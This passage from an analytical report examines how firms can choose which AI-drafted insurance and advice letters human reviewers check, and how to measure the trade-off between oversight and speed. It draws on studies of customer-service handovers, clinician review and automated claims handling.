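Such a result would be less reassuring for an advice firm. Programmers can test code automatically, and a faulty change often causes trouble within days, whereas the family's missing £160,000 of cover causes no trouble until the mother dies. The company is also a single case, and it was unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending on the tools.

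Data from elsewhere in software are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

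### A rule for choosing which letters to review

If the broker can't read everything, the firm should decide which letters he reads instead of leaving it to how tired he is. The calculation for one letter needs the following quantities:

- p is the chance that the letter is wrong.
- d is the broker's catch rate, and f is his wrong-override rate.
- H is the loss if a wrong letter reaches the client.
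- S is the loss if the broker spoils a correct one.
- c is the cost of his time, and w is the cost of the delay.

Without review, the expected loss is p·H. With review, it is p·(1 − d)·H for the errors he misses, plus (1 − p)·f·S for the letters he spoils, plus c and w. Review is worthwhile if the second total is smaller, which simplifies to:

p·d·H > c + w + (1 − p)·f·S

A broker should review a letter if the AI's error rate, multiplied by the share of errors the broker catches and by the loss from an error, exceeds the full cost of the review.

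If the mother has a 3% chance of dying during the couple's policy, a £160,000 shortfall is an expected loss of £4,800. Suppose that a spoiled letter costs a client £500 in unnecessary premiums, half an hour of the broker's time costs £30, and each hour a letter waits costs £1 because some clients lose patience and buy nothing. As before, the broker's catch rate is 60% and his wrong-override rate is 5%.

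Each letter an adviser accepts for review also delays the others, and this delay grows as he gets busier. In the queueing model, one more letter a day adds μ/(μ − λ)² days of waiting across all letters, where μ is the number of letters he can review a day and λ is the number he receives. That is 8 hours when he receives 12 letters a day and 128 hours when he receives 15.

| Letter | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Gain from review | Cost of review at 12 letters a day | Cost of review at 15 letters a day |
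|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, client changing jobs | 10% | £4,800 | £288 | £61 | £181 |
| New policy, ordinary case | 4% | £4,800 | £115 | £62 | £182 |
| Small top-up | 2% | £600 | £7 | £43 | £163 |

(For the top-up, a spoiled letter costs £100.)

With 12 letters a day, the broker should review both kinds of new policy. With 15, he should review only letters to clients who are changing jobs. The error rate above which reviewing a new policy is worthwhile rises from about 2.2% to 6.3%. *Queue & AI* predicts the same shift, but here the firm chooses it. The firm can tell the affected clients that nobody has checked their letters, whereas a broker who skips reviews under pressure still puts his name on the letters.

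The answer depends heavily on the loss H, which a firm can only estimate. If the firm triples its estimate because a family could lose its home after a large shortfall, the gain from reviewing an ordinary new policy rises to about £346, and review is worthwhile even at 15 letters a day. The firm would then need a second reviewer more than a rule for limiting review to risky cases.

The catch rate matters as much as the stakes. If the broker sees only the finished letter, he has almost no chance of finding an omitted job change, so d is close to zero and the firm spends £62 on review for almost no benefit. A firm should therefore check what its reviewers can see before it decides what to send them. The rule also accounts only for errors. A client may want a person to answer for the advice, or a law may require one, even where review isn't worth the money by this rule.

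### When the software's confidence is a poor guide

Many firms will want to use the software's own confidence to estimate p. In the earlier example, the broker reviewed only the 100 letters out of 1,000 that the software flagged. Those contained half of the errors, so the review cut the number of wrong letters from 40 to 32.

Suppose instead that the flags are no better than chance, so the 100 flagged letters contain only 4 errors. The broker corrects 2 or 3 of them but introduces errors into about 5 of the 96 correct letters. After 50 hours of review, his clients receive about 42 wrong letters, slightly more than the 40 they would have received without it. By the error-rate condition, his review helps only if at least 7.7% of the flagged letters are wrong. The flagged letters must therefore include at least 8 of the 40 errors, twice as many as chance would give.

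The firm could go a long time without finding this out, because nobody reads the 900 unflagged letters. The broker could check a random 5% of them. If the firm sends 1,000 letters a month, he would check 45 a month, or 540 a year. He would expect to find about 7 errors among the 540 if the flags work as first assumed and about 13 if they are worthless, so even a year of checking would give only a rough answer.

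*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or directed outside the organisation, as well as those in which the software has low confidence. An insurance firm might also review letters to clients who have recently been ill, are self-employed or about to be, or are replacing an existing policy. The couple's letter would still go out unreviewed unless the software asked every client about planned job changes.

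### When nobody can review a letter in time

A firm also needs to decide what happens when nobody has time to read a letter that the rule has picked out. *SARC* holds that a referral is useless if the average wait for review is longer than the period in which someone can undo the action, and it requires the software to treat the action as refused when no reviewer is available. For example, if a client can cancel a new policy within 30 days, a check can still put a mistake right in the second week but not in the sixth.

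Blocking an action until someone reviews it suits payments and file deletions better than life insurance. A family whose letter is waiting for review may have no cover at all, which could be worse than being underinsured by £160,000. If an insurer offers temporary cover, the firm could arrange it for the amount the software recommends and have the broker check the permanent policy afterwards.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. The firm would track how long cases have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause its least important work or bring in more reviewers. In an advice firm, that might mean postponing a marketing campaign until the broker has caught up.

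*Flow-by-Flow* argues that hiring is unlikely to keep up with review work for long. If that work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. But the paper is about institutions that must accept whatever people submit, such as patent offices and courts, and its argument excludes organisations that control their own caseload. An advice firm can turn clients away, though it may not want to.

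### Taking over a conversation: the Alibaba experiment

When the software talks to clients itself, a person can supervise several conversations and take over those that go wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, tested this kind of selective review on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, all the workers handled their own chats. Then 302 of them, chosen at random, began supervising an AI system on standard problems while still handling the rest themselves. The other 345 carried on as before.

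Standard problems that the AI could attempt made up about 6% of chats. An algorithm monitored the AI and handed a chat to the worker when the AI couldn't handle the problem or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also choose to step in.

On these standard problems, workers with the AI had 16.8% shorter chats than workers without it, but customers rated their chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Their customers were not significantly more likely to come back with the same problem within a week.

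Wang and colleagues then compared each kind of chat with similar chats that workers had handled without AI. Their percentages for time are differences in logarithms, which are close to the true percentages only for small changes, so the table also gives the converted figures.

| What happened | Chats | Change in time, as reported | Change in time, converted | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
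|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | none | none |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated customer | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | −0.86 | none |

("None" means no statistically significant change.)

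Workers who took over technical problems got the same ratings as workers who had handled the whole chat, although they needed more time. Those who took over frustrated customers did badly on every measure. They also sent fewer messages, 8.9 on average against 10.0 after a technical handover, and asked fewer questions. Wang and colleagues think that workers put in less effort once a conversation seems lost, and that they should step in sooner.

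The evidence for that remedy is weaker than the evidence for the overall effects. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it didn't randomize when they took over chats. The researchers matched chats on characteristics such as the type of problem and the customer's history, but they couldn't match them on how annoyed a customer would have become. Some customers who became frustrated with the AI might also have given a human worker a low rating. Only 17% of all chats received a rating.

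The last row of the table, the most relevant to selective review, shows that customers in chats where nobody stepped in were almost as dissatisfied as those the algorithm had recognised as frustrated. Their problems did not come back more often, so Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked the AI's manner. Whatever the reason, the monitoring missed a lot of dissatisfaction, and a firm that reviewed only flagged chats would not have seen it.

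The experiment also found that workers who had the AI got customer ratings 0.09 points higher on the 94% of chats that the AI didn't touch, probably because they switched less often between conversations. An advice firm's brokers might similarly do better on difficult cases if they no longer had to handle the easy ones.

Much else does not carry over. The average chat lasted under eight minutes and concerned problems with standard solutions, and the workers followed scripts and earned a fee per chat. The ratings measure customer satisfaction, not the quality of the advice. The AI also dates from 2024, and a newer system might frustrate fewer people. The finding about timing applies only to firms whose software talks to clients directly, because when a broker corrects a letter before the client sees it, the client has no reason to be frustrated. More importantly, a wrong recommendation may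 not annoy anyone. The couple would have been pleased with their letter, so an algorithm that looks for unhappy customers would not have flagged their case.

### Which questions advisers would hand over

Advisers may already have a good sense of which cases need them. In *AdvisorX*, Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2026) asked eight advisers of computer science students at a private American university to try a chatbot that drafts replies to students. Each adviser reviewed drafts for the same four questions and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to let the AI handle such a question.

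Advisers were most willing to hand over a question that a university document answered directly (4.12 on average), followed by one that no available source answered (3.88) and one that depended on the student's own record (3.62). They were least willing to hand over a question from a student at risk of failing a course (2.88). Most thought the draft for that student was accurate, but they wanted to reply in person because the student was in trouble and might need more than the rules.

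This ordering fits the review rule quite well, because a direct source makes an error less likely and easier to spot, and a student who may fail has more to lose. The advisers also valued the contact itself, which the rule leaves out. One said that advising sessions are sometimes the only way to get undergraduates to talk to their advisers. Likewise, when a client writes to ask about cancelling her policy because her husband has left, that may be the only time she talks to her adviser.

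Jiang and colleagues propose that the software answer routine factual questions without review and send the rest to an adviser. They cite research that classed 40% of common advising questions as factual. If 40% of the broker's 15 letters a day could skip his review, he would receive 9, and the average time for a letter to clear review, including the wait, would fall from 8 hours to just over one. That assumes the letters that skip review take as long to check as the others. If they took only ten minutes each, the remaining letters would average 43 minutes of review and take nearly four hours to clear.

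Eight advisers at one university are too few to establish the ordering, and their ratings differed widely from one another on every question except the first. The study measured what advisers were willing to delegate, not how often the AI was wrong. People can be comfortable delegating the wrong things, as the accountants who accepted uncertain output were. Jiang and colleagues also wrote the questions themselves, so each fell into one type. Real clients mix types. For example, a client might ask when a premium is due and mention a new job at the end of the message.

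### Physicians who review afterwards

A firm could also shorten each review by letting the software conduct the interview and having the adviser check the result later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement in medicine with a Google system. The AI questioned patients by text but was not allowed to diagnose them or recommend treatment. It then wrote a case note and a draft message to the patient. A physician read both alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

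The patients were actors playing 60 scenarios. Reviewing the AI's work took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation, so a physician could handle about two-thirds more cases in the same time. The comparison is rough because the time for full consultations comes from an earlier study.

The arrangement also means the physician doesn't have to be present during the conversation. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes the opposite design, in which a general practitioner must review every message from a medical chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes. Later review lets physicians work through cases at convenient times, and Vedadi and colleagues write that it removes the bottleneck of clinicians' availability. But each case still needs a physician's attention, so a clinic that takes on more than two-thirds more patients will have a queue again.

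The benefit of the remaining 60% of the time is less clear. Physicians approved the AI's message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of scenarios. When independent physicians compared the versions, they found that the edits had not improved the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios and had made it worse in 21.7%. According to the researchers' reading of the edits, physicians corrected invented details in the notes, but many other changes only made the notes shorter. In interviews, physicians described reviewing and editing as hard work.

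Vedadi and colleagues offer the reasonable defence that the reviewers and raters may have wanted different things from a note. Reviewers wrote partly with billing and later care in mind, and the simulation had no real clinic to write for. They also had no training in the task and could not contact the patient with questions, which some wanted to do.

This design is closer to the broker's work than the Alibaba chats are. The software gathers the facts, the adviser is responsible for the advice, and few people need life insurance the same day. With the transcript beside the draft, the broker could also find the mother's remark about her job. But he would have to read the whole conversation, and a firm that bought the system to save 40% of his time might not want him to spend the time.

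## How is the trade-off between oversight and speed measured?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measures the trade-off by pairing time saved with the change in the share of finished work that contains an error. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft unchecked and finishes in six. The second analyst saves far more time but leaves two errors that somebody will later have to find and correct. An advice firm also has to measure how much its advisers use AI and how far clients follow the advice.

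### Quality

The basic measure is the share of delivered recommendations that are wrong. A firm can't calculate it from its reviewers' corrections, because those errors were fixed before delivery. It needs an audit, in which someone independent examines a random sample of finished advice without knowing how the firm produced it. Lijo would audit work done without AI in the same way, because people make mistakes too. The firm should decide beforehand what counts as an error, and Lijo's test is whether the person responsible for the task would send the work back.

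To calculate the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, the auditor needs both the AI's original recommendation and the version the client received. The catch rate is based on the original recommendations that were wrong, and the wrong-override rate on those that were right. If the software saves the broker's edits over its own draft, the firm can't calculate either rate.

A firm that looks at only one of these rates can fool itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, uses signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones (d′) from a general leaning towards rejection (c). If H is the catch rate and F is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects, then:

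d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a lower c rejects more readily. The broker with a 60% catch rate and a 5% wrong-override rate has a d′ of about 1.9. If he becomes more suspicious but no better at spotting errors, and his catch rate rises to 80%, the formula puts his wrong-override rate at about 14.5%. With software that gets 10% of its letters wrong, his clients would receive about 151 wrong letters per 1,000 instead of 85, even though the firm's report would show a higher catch rate.

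Published rates are easy to misread because studies use the same words for different things. A "hit" in *Beyond Accuracy* is an error that the reviewer rejects, whereas in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) it is a correct recommendation that the person accepts. *Beyond AI advice* also counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, because accepting an answer you already held doesn't show that the AI influenced you. When first answers were not recorded, it estimates acceptance by comparison with a group working without the AI. For example, if 60% of advisers choose the right policy alone and 80% do so when the AI recommends it, the share has risen by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%.

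A broader measure is whether an independent re-check finds the recommendation suitable for the client. Another adviser works out a recommendation from the file and the meeting recording before seeing the one the client received. Re-checkers also make mistakes, and these matter most when unsuitable recommendations are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsuitable, and the re-checker spots 80% of them but wrongly rejects 3% of the suitable ones. He reports about 69 recommendations as unsuitable, of which about 29 were suitable. A third adviser should therefore settle disagreements.

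Complaints are the easiest measure to collect but the least complete, because clients don't always learn of an error, such as one that leaves them underinsured. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may also not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. It recommends also tracking how long complaints take to resolve, how many lead to a correction and whether the same problem recurs.

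### Speed

Adviser time is the total minutes people spend on a case, including instructing the software, checking its output and fixing mistakes. Firms should measure it with system logs or timers, not advisers' estimates. Lijo notes that experienced programmers in a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

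The choice of average can also change whether AI appears to save time. Suppose that AI lengthens a simple top-up from 20 minutes to 30 and shortens a retirement plan from 300 minutes to 200. The average of the two percentage changes is an 8% increase, but the adviser's total time falls by 28%, from 320 minutes to 230. Lijo's reanalysis of METR's data found that AI made programmers 19% slower on a typical task but increased their total hours by 24%. A firm that pays for hours should compare total hours.

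Elapsed time to advice runs from the client's request until the client receives the recommendation. Waiting time is the part of this period when nobody works on the case. Both come from time stamps. They matter more to clients than adviser time does, because a 30-minute review can add a day of waiting when the reviewer is busy.

The straight-through processing rate is the share of cases a firm completes without a person handling them. It depends on which cases the firm counts. In the Alibaba experiment by Wang and colleagues, the AI finished 35% of the chats it attempted, but that would be only about 2% of all chats if every worker had used it. A worker supervised even those chats.

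### Uptake

Software logs show the share of cases in which advisers use AI. They should also record what the AI did, because summarising a meeting is a very different use from choosing the policy. Surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI can't replace these logs, because a firm would answer yes even if only one adviser used a chatbot to draft emails.

To measure the share of clients who follow the advice, one can compare each recommendation with what the client has done by a fixed date, perhaps three months later. Some clients would have done the same without the advice, so Yang and colleagues recorded the bank customers' decisions before and after it. An adviser could do something similar by asking clients at the first meeting what they plan to do.

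Where the decision is an amount, a firm can calculate the weight given to advice:

weight = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

If a couple planned to buy £200,000 of cover, their broker recommended £500,000 and they bought £350,000, the weight of advice is 0.5, because they moved half of the way from their plan to the recommendation. It is 0 if they ignored the recommendation and 1 if they followed it exactly. Yang and colleagues decided against this measure because the customers in their study made yes-or-no choices. The measure also leaves out clients whose first choice matched the advice, since the formula would divide by zero, even though the advice may have made them more certain.

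A high weight doesn't mean that the advice was good. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants divided a pension among several products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could then revise their own. Given the same information, GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o, so people who fully followed one model (a weight of 1) would retire with quite different pensions from people who fully followed the other. The experiment also varied whether participants saw a written rationale, which separates the influence of the recommended portfolio from that of the explanation.

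### A comparison for 1,000 recommendations

In a hypothetical example, an AI produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer's catch rate is 60%, his wrong-override rate is 1%, and each review takes 30 minutes. Under selective review, he sees only the 20% of cases that are flagged. These contain 70% of the errors if the flag is strong and 30% if it is weak.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct advice spoiled | Errors reaching clients | Hours of review |
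|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Check of 10% after delivery | 3, after delivery | 1, after delivery | 50 | 50 |
| Selective review, weak flag | 9 | 2 | 43 | 100 |
| Selective review, strong flag | 21 | 2 | 31 | 100 |
| Full review | 30 | 10 | 30 | 500 |

A firm can compare the arrangements by plotting the errors that reach clients against hours of review. An arrangement is on the frontier if no other leaves as few errors in fewer hours, or fewer errors in the same hours. With no review, 50 errors reach clients, while full review takes 500 hours and leaves 30. Reviewing cases at random gives a straight line between these two points, so 100 hours leaves about 46 errors. The weak flag is barely better than that, while the strong flag leaves almost as few errors as full review in a fifth of the time.

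The slope between two points is the number of hours needed to avoid one error. Lijo calls the equivalent figure for an AI tool its break-even defect cost. With the strong flag, the first 100 hours avoid about one error for every 5 hours. Reviewing the other 800 cases takes 400 more hours and lowers the total by only about one error, because the reviewer corrects 9 errors and introduces 8. With the weak flag, those 400 hours lower the total by 13 errors, or about one for every 30 hours.

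Weighting errors by the harm they do can change the answer. Take the earlier figures of £4,800 for a missed error, £500 for a spoiled letter and £60 for an hour of review. Even with the strong flag, the extra 400 hours would prevent about £43,000 of harm, cause about £4,000 and use £24,000 of the reviewer's time. Full review would be worthwhile unless the delay costs more than the remaining £15,000. A firm should therefore plot expected harm as well as the number of errors.

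Lijo calculates how long correcting a wrong answer can take before it cancels the time AI saves. The calculation uses an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so the tool saved time overall only if the firm could correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. Few clients would accept this trade-off, and few wrong recommendations can be corrected that quickly.

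*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws a frontier from real AI output. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. They had 16 systems answer 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A rule then decided which answers a clinician had to check. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but reaching a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A firm choosing by accuracy would have picked GPT-5.4 and needed about 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases. The frontier measures the number of cases reviewed rather than the time spent, so it would understate the burden of review if the flagged cases also took longer to check.

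Better software may not reduce the errors that reach clients. Lijo models a reviewer who checks each draft only for as long as it is worthwhile. As the AI improves, this reviewer checks less, and the share of errors reaching clients stays the same until the AI is reliable enough to need no checking. The AI reaches that point at an error rate of about 0.85% if an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to undo once it has reached a client. A firm that upgraded its software and measured only quality might therefore wrongly conclude that it had gained nothing.

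### Traps in reading the figures

A low override rate can mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewer is missing its errors. In the example, a broker who reviews everything overrides about 40 of the 1,000 recommendations. Suppose that figure falls to 16. If the software is now wrong in only 1% of cases, his clients receive about 14 errors. If it is still wrong in 5% of cases, but he has stopped reading closely, catches only 20% of its errors and wrongly changes 0.6% of its correct recommendations, they receive about 46.

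*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and holds that someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, so firms should also read individual cases. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on home-finding software, suggests tracking how often users open the explanations. If they rarely do and still accept most recommendations, they are probably not checking the recommendations. The equivalent for the broker is how often he opens the meeting recording, although he could open it without listening.

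**Hidden alternatives.** When a person replaces the software's recommendation, nobody learns how that recommendation would have turned out, as with the Chinese lender's loans. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people without bail. If the judge demanded bail, the researchers could not see what the person would have done without it.

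In one experiment, a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she handles two random groups of 500 people. Without the algorithm, she releases 380, and 80 of them commit another crime. With it, she releases 370, and 76 do. She has made 4 fewer wrong releases, but she has also released only 294 harmless people instead of 300. Random groups should contain about the same number of harmless people, so about 6 more of them must have faced bail. On balance, she made about two more mistakes with the algorithm. This method measures the difference in mistakes between the groups, but not the error rate of either.

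In the real trial, which covered 1,891 hearings, the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate, and the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than she did. The algorithm was a simple score based on age and criminal history, so the result is weak evidence about current software. The method would suit an advice firm whose advisers must make the final decision, if the firm can see the outcomes.

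An insurance firm usually can't judge advice by its outcomes. If 3% of clients die while their policies run, 50 wrong recommendations will lead to only one or two claims that expose the mistake, perhaps twenty years later and long after the firm has replaced the software. Bad pension advice takes as long to show if the client's money runs out at 78. Markets and luck also affect the result, so a client can do well on bad advice. Firms have to judge the advice on what the adviser could have known at the time, so re-checking the advice is more useful than looking at the eventual outcome.

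Time saved on drafting may be spent on checking. OpenAI announced that AI models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates the gain with review included, using the test's own figures for GPT-5, a model from 2025. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task, the model produces a draft in about 4.5, and reviewing the draft takes 109. Even if every draft were perfect, the reviewed work would be only 3.6 times faster. If the model gets one attempt per task and the expert redoes failed drafts from scratch, the work is 1.12 times faster. The calculation assumes that the review finds every error.

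Firms automate the easy cases first, so the error rates of software and advisers are comparable only when they cover the same kind of case. If software gets 2% of simple top-ups wrong and advisers get 5% of complicated plans wrong, the software looks better, even though the advisers might get only 1% of the top-ups wrong.

Using trial results to choose which types of case to automate creates a subtler error, because some types do well by luck. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time on every type of case, and a firm tries it on ten files of each type and automates those on which it gets at least nine right. Lijo calculates that about 38% of the types will pass, with an apparent accuracy of 93%, but the software will be wrong in 20% of those cases once the firm stops reviewing them. The firm should choose the types using one set of files and test the software on another, as Chatrath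 and colleagues do. As a rule of thumb, if an auditor finds no errors in n files, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, so a firm needs about 300 files without an error to be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of top-ups are wrong.

### A study that would settle the matter

An advice firm could answer most of these questions with one experiment. Within each type of case, it would randomly assign new cases to full or selective review and store the AI's original recommendation for every one. Independent advisers would then judge the original and final versions, with access to the meeting recording but without knowing which arrangement produced them. The firm could use their judgments of the originals to assess AI-only advice without giving it to any client. It could also calculate the catch rate and the wrong-override rate from the judgments, without waiting until clients retire or die.

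Clients follow advice more readily when an adviser's name is on it, so the two groups' letters should describe the process in the same words. The firm could truthfully tell everyone that software drafts its letters and that advisers check some of them. To measure the effect of the name, it could add the adviser's name to a random half of the reviewed letters.

Measuring waiting time requires a different study design. Cases in full review lengthen the queue for cases in selective review, so assigning individual cases to the two arrangements would obscure the difference in waiting time. Instead, whole teams could switch between the arrangements every few weeks, in random order.

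Planting errors makes the catch rate quicker to measure. If the true catch rate is about 60%, 200 planted errors would let the firm estimate it to within about 7 percentage points. Collecting 200 natural errors would take 4,000 recommendations if 5% of them contained an error. But too many planted errors would make reviewers more alert than usual, and some types are easier to catch than others. In Lijo's own experiment, AI reviewers checking financial briefs against company filings caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company but between 44% and 67% of other kinds of error.

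The study would have to be large. Distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 3% takes about 1,500 recommendations in each group. Showing that selective review is at most one percentage point worse than full review takes about 3,600 per group. Re-checking all 7,200 cases at half an hour each would take 3,600 hours, so only a large firm, or several firms working together, could run it. Results from a handful of advisers would also be unreliable however many cases they handled, because one unusually careful adviser would affect the results of every case he handled.

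No published study has all of these features.

| Study | What the researchers varied at random | How they judged quality | What is missing for an advice firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, savings bank | The source named to customers | Whether borrowers repaid | Time; only 24 loans |
| Wang and colleagues, Alibaba | Which workers supervised an AI | Ratings and repeat contacts | A check of whether the answers were right |
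| Ben-Michael and colleagues, bail hearings | Whether the judge saw a recommendation | Later crimes and missed court dates | Time, and a comparison of forms of review |
| Chatrath and colleagues, patient records | Nothing | Reference answers | Reviewers doing their normal work |
| Lijo, company filings | The error rate that reviewers were told | Planted errors with known answers | Human reviewers |

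The savings-bank study is closest to this report's subject, because professional bankers reviewed an AI's advice and real customers acted on it. The Alibaba experiment measured speed and quality together inside a working business, so its method is the closest fit for measuring the trade-off.

Experiments on oversight elsewhere mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, according to Dhanorkar and colleagues. The programmers they interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and sometimes treated passing automatic tests as a guarantee that the code was right. Participants who know their task is to find errors probably check more carefully, so a firm should run its own study until reviewers have returned to their usual habits.

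## How does adviser-led insurance compare with fully automated services?

Advisers and software are easier to compare in insurance than in most other advisory fields, because companies sell similar policies both ways. A family can buy home cover from a broker who visits the house or from an app that asks a few questions. The app is usually quicker, but it is much harder to find out which one gives the family the right cover, because insurers mostly publish figures on speed, cost and growth.

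### How insurance reaches a client

An insurer takes on a client's risk in return for a premium and pays the claims. An agent sells policies on behalf of one or more insurers, whereas a broker acts for the client and compares several insurers' offers. A direct insurer sells through its own website, app or call centre, without agents or brokers. Comparison websites list prices and refer customers to the seller.

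Insurance involves much the same steps whether it is sold through an adviser or an automated service. Someone works out what cover the client needs (advice), and the insurer decides whether to accept the risk and at what price (underwriting). The client pays, usually renews car or home cover every year, and occasionally makes a claim. An app can skip the advice by having customers choose their own cover.

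Clients rely on the person who sold them a policy partly because they can't judge it themselves. Someone who claims once in twenty years discovers what the policy excludes when it is too late to change it. A broker with 500 such clients sees about 25 claims a year and learns which exclusions surprise people. The broker can also argue with the insurer on a client's behalf.

Insurers usually pay the broker a commission, a share of the premium. The client gets no separate bill, and the broker has a reason to look after the client until the next renewal, but he also earns more by selling more cover. If the couple's broker raises their cover from £340,000 to £500,000, his commission rises, so they may mistake an honest correction for a sales pitch.

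Commission also limits who gets advice. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly through chatbots, had an average premium of $440 per customer in September 2026, according to Zacks' *Compared to Estimates, Lemonade (LMND) Q3 Earnings* (2026). At a commission of 15%, a broker would earn $66 a year from such a customer, which covers less than an hour of work at $80 an hour. A company that spends $40,000 on insurance would bring in $6,000, enough for 75 hours. Even before chatbots, brokers could seldom afford to give much advice on small policies. The realistic alternative for many of Lemonade's customers is therefore another company's web form rather than an adviser.

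### Small claims

Small claims suit automation because an invoice is often enough to decide them and a mistake costs little. According to Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with American regulators, a bot took 96% of customers' first reports of a loss at the end of 2025, but software completed only about 55% of claims from start to finish. The bot passes a claim to staff if it isn't authorized to settle it or finds something suspicious.

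The German insurer Allianz automates some claims fully and keeps a person involved in others. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes German pet insurance software that reads the customer's invoice, compares it with the policy, and sends uncertain cases to staff. Its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, an Australian system for claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils during a power cut. Six AI programs plan the workflow, protect the data, check the policy, confirm that there was a storm, look for fraud and calculate the payment. A seventh writes a summary for a claims handler, who decides whether to pay.

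| Claims | What a person does | Share completed without a person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade, all types | Handles claims the bot passes on | About 55% | Instant or nearly so, if automated |
| Allianz, pets in Germany | Handles uncertain cases | 49.7% in 2025 | A few hours for simple claims |
| Allianz, spoiled food in Australia | Decides every payment | None | Less than a day |

The Australian programs finish in under five minutes, so if a customer gets a decision after five hours, the software accounts for less than 2% of the time and the rest is probably mostly waiting. German claims that need no one's approval also take a few hours, so a person's final decision may add little delay to small claims. This is only weak evidence, because the two systems handle different claims in different countries.

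A storm would strain the arrangement more, because thousands of refrigerators would fail at once. If 2,000 customers claim and each approval takes two minutes, one handler needs about 67 hours, and eight handlers need about a working day. Having a person approve each A$250 payment is worthwhile only if it is quick. With the broker's 60% catch rate and an error rate of 4%, each approval prevents an average loss of A$6, which pays for three minutes of work at A$120 an hour.

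Allianz's descriptions of the system do not quite agree. Allianz says in one article that "payout decisions are never automated", but in the other it mentions human involvement only for possible rejections. Reviewing only rejections is a different safeguard from reviewing every payment, though it would be a sensible form of selective review, because a wrong rejection hurts the customer while a wrong payment costs the insurer at most A$500.

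The time savings are also uncertain. Allianz claims an 80% reduction in processing time, but it gives the old time as "four days or more" in one article and around seven days in the other. An 80% cut from four days leaves about 19 hours, which fits "less than one day", but from seven days it leaves about 34 hours. When Allianz Australia (2026) announced an award for the system, it wrote only that the system "has the potential" to reduce the average time.

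Lemonade's cost figures are also favourable but hard to interpret. Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability* puts its claims-handling cost at 7% in late 2025, down from 13% three years earlier, although the number of claims had grown more than 2.5 times. The company describes this as nearly tripling its efficiency. However, insurers express this cost as a percentage of premiums, so raising prices by 20% would have cut 13% to about 10.8% without any change in how staff worked. A shift towards small, simple claims would also reduce it.

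For harder claims, Allianz's Insurance Copilot tool points out facts a claims handler might miss. According to Allianz, the handler checks them and makes the decision. The company also expects the tool to prevent unnecessary payments, which helps keep premiums down, but a tool that mainly flags reasons to pay less could lead even a careful handler to underpay. To detect this, the company would have to count underpayments as well as overpayments.

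### Car, home and renters cover

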